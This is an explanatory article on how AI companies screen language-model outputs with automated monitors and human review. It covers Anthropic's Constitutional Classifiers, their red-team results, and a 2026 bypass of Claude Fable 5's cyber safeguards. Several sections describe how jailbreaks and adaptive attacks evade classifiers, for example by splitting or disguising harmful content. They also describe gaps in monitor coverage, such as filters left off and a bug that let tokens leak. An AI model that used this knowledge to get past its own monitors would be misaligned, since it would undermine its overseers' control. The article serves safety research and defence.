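# Human review of flagged language-model outputs, and why automated monitors miss new attacks

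## From automated flag to human decision

Companies that run large language models, which are programs that write answers to whatever users type, look for misuse partly by having people review flagged outputs. The user's text is the prompt, and a prompt together with its answer makes one exchange. The large services handle far too many exchanges for people to read, so software screens them first. This software is called a monitor, which means any automated system that scores prompts, answers or whole conversations for harm or misuse. It flags the ones that look bad, and staff read some of those. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a loop of four stages: labelling examples, detection, review and appeals, and auditing. It adds that the number of cases often overwhelms the reviewers.

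OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all have policies that let employees or contractors read certain conversations, according to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*. This review is limited because human attention is scarce and people who read only flagged items see only what the monitor picks.

### One exchange through the pipeline

Most monitors consist of classifiers, which are trained models that give a text a label or a probability. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a dangerous pathogen. One classifier gives the prompt a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another may score the answer. The operator sets the threshold for flagging, so this exchange would be flagged at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones.

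Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once beside the conversation, each built to detect one type of harm. Together they have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) without using too much computing power or disrupting innocent users. Companies also use blocklists and hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known illegal images.

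Monitors also differ in how much text they examine at a time. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against attacks on language models, groups them by whether they examine single tokens, whole sequences or whole sessions. This matters because a message that is harmless on its own can be alarming as part of a series.

A flag can lead to several things:

- A block. A monitor that sits in the path of the request and can stop it is a guardrail. Anthropic can also steer the answer, by adding instructions that the model receives along with the prompt, and stops the answer entirely only in a narrow set of cases.
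- A log entry, which may count towards a pattern. Microsoft, in its documentation of abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud, describes scoring customers on how often harmful content turns up, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional.
- Escalation, which passes the item to a more expensive judge, either a larger classifier or a person.

A system can both block an answer and send it for review. For biology questions, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the filter blocks the unsafe answer, the block triggers an automated review, and a person steps in when needed. Microsoft follows a similar order. By default, a language model reviews the flagged content, and an employee may take over when the model's confidence falls below a set level or the automated reviewer is unavailable. Human reviewers therefore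 tend to get the cases that automated review could not settle, which are likely to be harder than the average flag.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how reviewers decide cases of possible violence. Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it, and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss it as low risk, send it on for a closer look, or find a violation. If the violation merits a ban, the user loses that account and any others they hold, but can appeal. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, and notifies the police when it judges the risk to others to be imminent and credible. Microsoft, whose customers are mostly businesses building their own products, emails the customer first and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

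OpenAI says it involves people because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without identifying intent or nuance. A novelist and a would-be attacker may type much the same sentence. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement of that company's practice, adds that human reviews also serve to audit the automated systems. Each verdict on a user also shows whether the monitor was right to raise the flag, and an operator can use it to correct the monitor.

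### Before an output takes effect, and afterwards

In a chat service, automated checks usually come before human review. Microsoft runs its guardrails while the model is producing the answer, but its human reviewers can open only material that the monitoring system has already flagged or that belongs to a suspected pattern of abuse. A reviewer who later finds something dangerous in a conversation can suspend the account or correct the monitor, but if the guardrail let the answer through, the user already has it.

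Review before the fact holds the output until a person approves it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the example of a system that drafts replies to customers. A monitor checks the model's internals for signs that it has confused two names, and flagged drafts wait for a senior agent. The paper assumes that 2% of queries contain such an error, that each missed error costs $50 and that each false flag costs $0.42. Without a monitor, errors would cost $1,000 per thousand queries. With the best setting, the expected cost falls to $8.96. However, the monitor raised no false flags at the chosen threshold and had to detect only one narrow, well-understood kind of mistake. Few monitors for misuse have so easy a task. A more general finding is that the best setting depends on how common errors are and on what missed errors and false flags cost. With errors in 20% of queries, a looser combination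 of two monitors was cheapest, even counting its extra false flags.

Holding outputs back makes most sense in critical applications, where a wrong output can cause serious or irreversible harm, such as a dose that a nurse will give or a command that opens a valve. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid users to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in thirteen sensitive areas, including medicine, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rule applies to these decisions whether or not a monitor has raised a flag. Review can't depend on a flag because a wrong dose can come from an honest question, and a classifier trained to find misuse isn't designed to catch that error. The reviewer would normally be employed by the hospital rather than by OpenAI.

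Microsoft lets eligible customers with highly sensitive or confidential data apply to have human review switched off, and it warns that abuse detection may then be less accurate. Hospitals and law firms are plausible applicants. The supplier's review after the fact may therefore be missing in some of the settings where a wrong output does the most damage, so the customer's own checks beforehand matter more.

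### Errors, jailbreaks and novel attacks

A monitor can err by flagging a harmless item (a false positive) or by missing a harmful one (a false negative). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags. A monitor can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse.

Some false positives come to light because the people they affect complain. In the July edition of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned, or about one in every nine or ten appeals. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the previous half-year, about one in thirty. The higher reversal rate may mean that the faster banning was also less accurate, but it is weak evidence, since most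 banned users never appeal and someone running hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to. The totals also include bans for breaking rules unrelated to harmful content, such as using the service from an unsupported region, and they do not separate bans that a person decided from bans that software issued. No comparable figures exist for false negatives, because users who get a harmful answer past the monitor do not report it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists reports from users and outsiders among its sources, and these can reveal some misses, mostly where a third party has come across the result.

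Some false negatives happen by chance, and others happen because someone deliberately evaded the monitor. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. It may have to get past both the model's training to refuse and the monitors around it. Many jailbreaks are old and widely known, and a monitor whose training data include them has a fair chance of spotting them.

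A novel attack is one whose form or subject is unlike anything in the monitor's training data. When the form is new, the user requests a familiar harm in a way the training data doesn't cover. When the subject is new, the request may be in plain words, and the monitor passes it because nobody had thought of that harm when they assembled the examples, as with a type of fraud that did not exist last year. Training on more varied examples of the same harm may help the monitor catch new forms. Someone has to notice and define a new harm before there are any examples to train on.

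Security engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson contrasted systems that look for signatures of known attacks with systems that flag anything unusual. Signature-based systems detect known attacks quickly but do poorly on unknown ones. Systems that flag unusual behaviour can catch new attacks, but an attacker may gradually train them to treat his behaviour as normal.

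Anthropic's child-safety figures show the same division of labour. The company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which can find only images already on file, and 2,018 came from a classifier for uncatalogued material. These figures cover only what Anthropic found, and it is unknown how much uncatalogued material the classifier missed.

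*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts and shows how far performance can fall on unfamiliar material. The model with the best overall score, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts taken from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. Harder new prompts could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because another model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points between the two sets. The paper suggests that the benchmark prompts had leaked into training data.

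### Ten million exchanges a day

In a hypothetical example, a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,905 |

The general formula, with *p* for the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless exchanges wrongly flagged, is

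precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here that gives 95 out of 5,095, or about 2%. At three minutes a case the queue takes about 255 hours to read, the full working day of 32 reviewers, who will see some fifty harmless exchanges for each harmful one. (They will also make mistakes of their own, as trials with doctors and programmers have measured.)

Better recall barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still have a precision of 2%. Cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth, 0.005%, raises precision to 16%. Axelsson found the same pattern in his example of a small computer installation with 100,000 logged events a day and two intrusions. With one false alarm per thousand events, precision was about 2% even if the system caught both intrusions. Reaching 66% required cutting false alarms to one per 100,000 events. He also worried about how operators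 would respond, because studies in power stations and mills suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. He conceded that nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection.

The base-rate fallacy here is judging a detector without accounting for how rare the harm is, and ordinary test sets make this mistake more likely. On a test set that is half harmful, the hypothetical monitor would show a precision above 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates precision for traffic that is 1%, 5% or 10% harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's misbehaviour before it acts, uses 8%, taking the rate of malicious user queries as the closest available stand-in.

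If 8% of outputs were harmful, 99.4% of the hypothetical monitor's flags would be correct, but there would be about 765,000 a day, enough to occupy some 4,800 reviewers. Which scenario is more realistic depends on what counts as harmful. Rule-breaking in general is common, while requests for help with a weapon are presumably very rare. In either case, the operator needs a rule for choosing which flags a person reviews.

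The five missed exchanges never reach the queue. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and produces 400 more harmful exchanges a day, none of which the monitor can detect. Recall falls from 95% to 19%, but the queue still holds 5,095 items, its precision is still 2%, and the 32 reviewers have the same workload. Reading unflagged exchanges at random would not help much. A second team reading 5,000 of them a day would find, on average, one of the original misses about every 400 days, and one harmful exchange about every five days after the jailbreak had spread.

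Any service that has people review a monitor's flags therefore faces three questions, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 bear on all of them. When should a person review a flag, given that most flags are false or there are too many to read? What does the operator learn from a review, besides how to handle one user? And what do reviewers never see because the monitor didn't flag it?

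## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: what a strong automated monitor catches

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails that block answers that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They score traffic to and from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, and can stop an answer partway through without human approval. Anthropic has offered outsiders money to get past the classifiers and has published the results. These results allow a rough estimate of what the classifiers miss, which can't be counted from ordinary traffic.

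### From written rules to a trained classifier

The classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples for chemical weapons, where the model may explain high-school chemistry and list common medications but may not discuss acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list supplies harmless examples close to the boundary, which keeps the classifier from blocking too much.

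The researchers use language models to turn the rules into training data. A model that was not trained to refuse harmful requests writes prompts for every category in the constitution and then answers them. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and have it generate new ones. They then add harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors rather than from real users.

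Anthropic can therefore generate harmful training examples without waiting for reviewers to find real misuse. Once someone recognises a new threat, Anthropic can add it to the constitution, generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

A classifier that checks answers estimates at each token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. To choose thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many settings on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much. They kept the settings that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding a limit on false positives. On WildChat's longer conversations, for instance, the guarded system's rate of wrongful refusals could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the unguarded system's. Anthropic thus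 decides first how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse, and the number of missed attacks depends on that choice.

### The 2025 version

The first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a method that got it to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, a monitor that refuses this much ordinary traffic is likely to be hard to get past, and it is of little use to a business.

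Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded in an automated test fell from 86% to 4.4%. The test included 5,681 attempts using techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training examples, so it gives some evidence about new attacks. But the prompts came from a fixed collection, whereas a real attacker can change approach after failing.

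In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for a week and invited anyone to try to get past them on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic pointed out that an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. It also said that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers if those users had found a weakness.

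### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began their redesign by attacking the old system, which scored prompts with one classifier and answers with another. Attackers could get past both by splitting or disguising harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. The attacks also made the model less competent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. This drop offers some protection, since worse answers help an attacker less, but the difference between the two attacks suggested to the researchers that others might reduce accuracy even less.

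Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then the answer, in batches of tokens as the model writes it, always together with the prompt. An answer that looks innocent by itself can be recognizably harmful when read with the instructions that produced it. The existing prompt classifier worked well in the new role, so the researchers didn't need a special training method. But it was larger than the old answer classifier, so running it on answers as well as prompts raised the cost of the safeguards by about 50%.

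### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a small classifier scores every exchange and escalates about 10% to a larger one that decides whether to block. Because a flag from the small classifier leads only to a closer check, they could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

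Screening an exchange with the small classifier takes about a third as much compute as running the larger one. Escalating a tenth of the traffic adds, on average, 0.10 of a larger-classifier run per exchange, so screening accounts for about 77% of the total. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

The larger classifier can only correct errors among the exchanges it receives. If the smaller one gives a harmful exchange a low score, nothing further happens.

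### Linear probes

The final design, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, replaces the small classifier with something much cheaper. As Claude processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model needs them to produce its text and would then discard them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

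P(*y* = 1 | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ) = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

- *x*₁ … *x*ₜ are the tokens of the exchange up to position *t*.
- *y* = 1 means that the exchange as a whole is harmful, so the left-hand side is the estimated probability of harm given the text so far.
- ψₜ is the list of activations at position *t*. The best probe joins the activations from all layers into one list.
- *W* is the list of learned weights, one for each activation, and *W*ᵀψₜ is the weighted sum.
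- *b* is a learned constant that moves every score up or down.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 3 becomes about 0.95.

The total before the sigmoid is called a logit. A single odd token can produce a very high logit, so during training the researchers average the logits over 16 consecutive tokens. In live use they use a running average instead, which needs less memory.

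Labels pose a harder problem, because each one applies to an entire exchange. A conversation may start with several innocent paragraphs and turn harmful only near the end, yet the label marks all of it as harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat the innocent opening as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the error at each position its own weight:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

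Here *z̄*ₜ is the averaged logit at position *t*, the sum runs over all scored positions *s*, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With τ set to 1, as in the paper's tests, a position with a logit of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a logit of −4. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for scoring an innocent opening as harmless, even if the conversation turns harmful later, but a heavy penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. This weighting suits a system in which one high score ends the answer.

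The probe saves a lot of computation because Claude has already computed the activations. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, which uses Google's openly available Gemma models, a probe across all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier that needs much more computation, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

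The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two separate classifiers. In the production system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Google DeepMind also uses cascades that begin with a probe, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

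Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. At a service with ten million exchanges a day, the probe would escalate 550,000 and the system would refuse about 5,000.

The production system's 0.05% refusal rate covers everything it flagged, rightly or wrongly, so the share of harmless queries refused may be lower, although Anthropic describes the whole figure as refusals of harmless queries. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, which overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is closer to a third. The exchange classifier (0.038%) and the cascade (0.036%)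 both refused less than the production system.

### How often red-teamers got through

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs by red-teaming, the authorised practice of trying to break a system to find its weaknesses. They gave participants eight CBRN questions and asked for one method that would make the protected model answer all of them. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

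To grade the answers, the researchers had an unprotected model answer the same questions. Language models turned its answers into a checklist for each question and counted how many items each answer a red-teamer obtained covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. A method that passed on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The main measure is the vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries red-teamers sent.

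| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals are based on a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events that happen independently at a steady average rate. They are wide because the counts are small. The 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 for a count of 2, and from about 1.6 to 11.7 for a count of 5. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the ranges in the table.

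The exchange classifier's observed rate was less than half that of the old design, but the top of its interval is just as high. If it had been no better than the old design, red-teamers would have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in four. If the production system had been no better than the old design, they would have found one or none about one time in seven.

The evidence is stronger when the three newer designs are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the newer designs' favour slightly less than one time in twenty, so judging prompts and answers together probably did help. Cunningham and colleagues rank the production system first, but the counts provide very little evidence about which of the newer designs is strongest.

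Even these intervals are too narrow if the discoveries were not independent, and they may not have been, since a participant who finds one weakness can try variations on it. The researchers also changed the conditions for the tests of the cascade and the production system. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with checklists, and let them send queries without using up credits. The samples should have made attacks easier to find. Free queries may have encouraged more half-hearted attempts, which would lower the rate without making the system safer. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5, though the researchers believe the classifiers matter more than the model.

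Universal jailbreaks, which worked on all eight questions, were rarer still. There were four among the attacks on the old design and one among those on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours according to its finder. Red-teamers in the bounty programme found none for the cascade, and none for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But at the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would yield only about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about one time in three. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the production system is harder to break than the old one.

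A bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme, using automated tools and a good deal of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that bounty participants had not found in 569,000 queries.

Other testers have had similar success with adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from the American and British governments' AI institutes found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defences and built software that developed a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic used the findings to improve its filters. The British institute found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, including other companies' systems, according to UKTN's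 *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

Anthropic has since compared an automated attacker with the people in its bounty programmes. In a safety roadmap entry dated 19 October 2026, it reported a test on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and took 24 to 48 hours where the bounties had taken weeks or months. Hours of human red-teaming are therefore a poor guide to how long a classifier would hold against a well-equipped attacker. Defenders can run the same tool on a new classifier before releasing it.

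### Subjects and traffic outside the classifiers' reach

Cunningham and colleagues state that no defence is perfectly robust, and their measurements apply only to CBRN questions. A similar constitution could cover fraud or stalking, but the discovery rates would not apply. In those areas, the boundary between harmful and harmless requests might be much less clear, and harmful requests might be more common.

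Anthropic has added a layer called self-assessment to detect a wider range of misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each answer, a short instruction prompts Claude to state whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and its priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two automated monitors, so they don't account for harms that both miss.

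The false-positive rate was 1%, twenty times the share of traffic that the production CBRN system flags. On ten million exchanges a day, that would mean about 100,000 false flags. That rate would be hard to accept in a guardrail that blocks answers, but this assessment runs after the answer, and reviewers can use its priority score to choose which flags to read first. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

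A classifier also has no effect on traffic that bypasses it. Anthropic lets some users use models whose answers these classifiers don't restrict. During the bounty programme for the first prototype, a software error also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content.

A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors produced some 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so reviewers received no flags.

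Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search what people had typed over the whole period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. The search was possible only because the transcripts had been stored, and it could find only the harmful content that Sonnet 5 was able to detect.

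The focus on universal jailbreaks leaves another gap, because a method that works on one or two questions falls below the six-question threshold for a high-risk vulnerability but may still give an attacker everything they need. According to Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic described the bypass that preceded the US government's action against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as potentially "narrow, non-universal".

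## Claude Fable 5: a bypass the monitors missed

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new language model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Claude Fable 5, released to the public, had classifiers intended to block help with cyberattacks. Three days later both were offline, because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and the US government had responded with export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) credits Amazon with the discovery and mentions no alert from the company's own monitors.

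### From release to return

Anthropic and outside testers had attacked the safeguards heavily before the release. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, and no universal one. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8, though the company said that most of the test tasks were simple and unlike real cyber work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect more bypasses.

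Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the Treasury Secretary, and that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

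Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred every foreign national from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

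On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that weeks of negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Amazon's researchers were in a better position than Anthropic's reviewers to notice the failure because they knew which requests Fable was supposed to refuse and could see that it had answered. A reviewer who read only flagged exchanges would not have seen one that the classifier had failed to flag.

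### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is a hard subject for a classifier because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A company that wants to repair its software first has to find the flaws in it. In a post published in early July, Anthropic divided cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
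| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

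Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected the refusals to annoy users.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 security-related requests include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier scores each request from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.8, it blocks 90 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, while lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises those numbers to 98 and 1,500. The lower threshold blocks about 160 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, falls from 31% to 6%.

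The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. Suppose a request to build an exploit scores 0.9, a request to look for well-known flaws scores 0.5, and a jailbreak lowers both scores by 0.3. With the threshold at 0.8, the exploit request drops to 0.6 and gets through. With the threshold at 0.4, the classifier still blocks the exploit request, and the jailbreak only gets the search for well-known flaws through. A jailbreak that lowered the scores by 0.6 would get the exploit request through at either threshold.

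Anthropic placed Amazon's discovery in the margin. It distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which unblock requests in the margin; narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

If that is right, Amazon had found that the monitor failed to block requests its designers wanted blocked as a precaution. This was not quite a false negative, since the requests were probably harmless. The line between the two middle categories depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, and a classifier can hardly determine that from the wording of a request. People had to settle the question afterwards by giving the same task to other models.

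### The repair

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic finished this work less than three weeks after the suspension. It followed the usual order for retraining a monitor, in which people confirm the miss before they train the classifier to catch it.

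The figure covers one known technique. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of attempts behind it or the classifier's performance against variations that someone might design after seeing the fix. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Amazon had got past the old ones, so safeguards can receive a favourable overall verdict and still have a specific hole.

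Four weeks later, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This is better evidence of general strength than the 99% figure, because FAR.AI is independent and tested rival models the same way. It may be weak evidence about narrow bypasses, which might not have counted as reliable help with an attack.

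The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, which makes the fix hard to judge. Programmers send such requests all day, so even a small increase would affect many of them. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead, so a programmer usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

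Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had found with Fable 5. Under this arrangement, someone who tries the technique now may get much the same result from the older model, unless it refuses. If the information was never dangerous, that matters little, but in that case the new classifier also adds little protection here.

### The dispute over seriousness

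Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and had not broken the safeguards as a whole.

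Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask and that every AI model needs to be able to help with. Anthropic had given her the report, but she said in an article quoted by Willison that the company wasn't paying her. Willison also quotes the argument that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. If so, a better classifier can't fully solve the problem, because it would have to distinguish between people who type similar requests with different intentions.

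The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS, and treated the bypass as a threat to national security. An official told Axios that other models were not threats of the same kind because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the abilities that the safeguard restricted matter more than what Amazon extracted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so any way past the classifiers might give access to those abilities.

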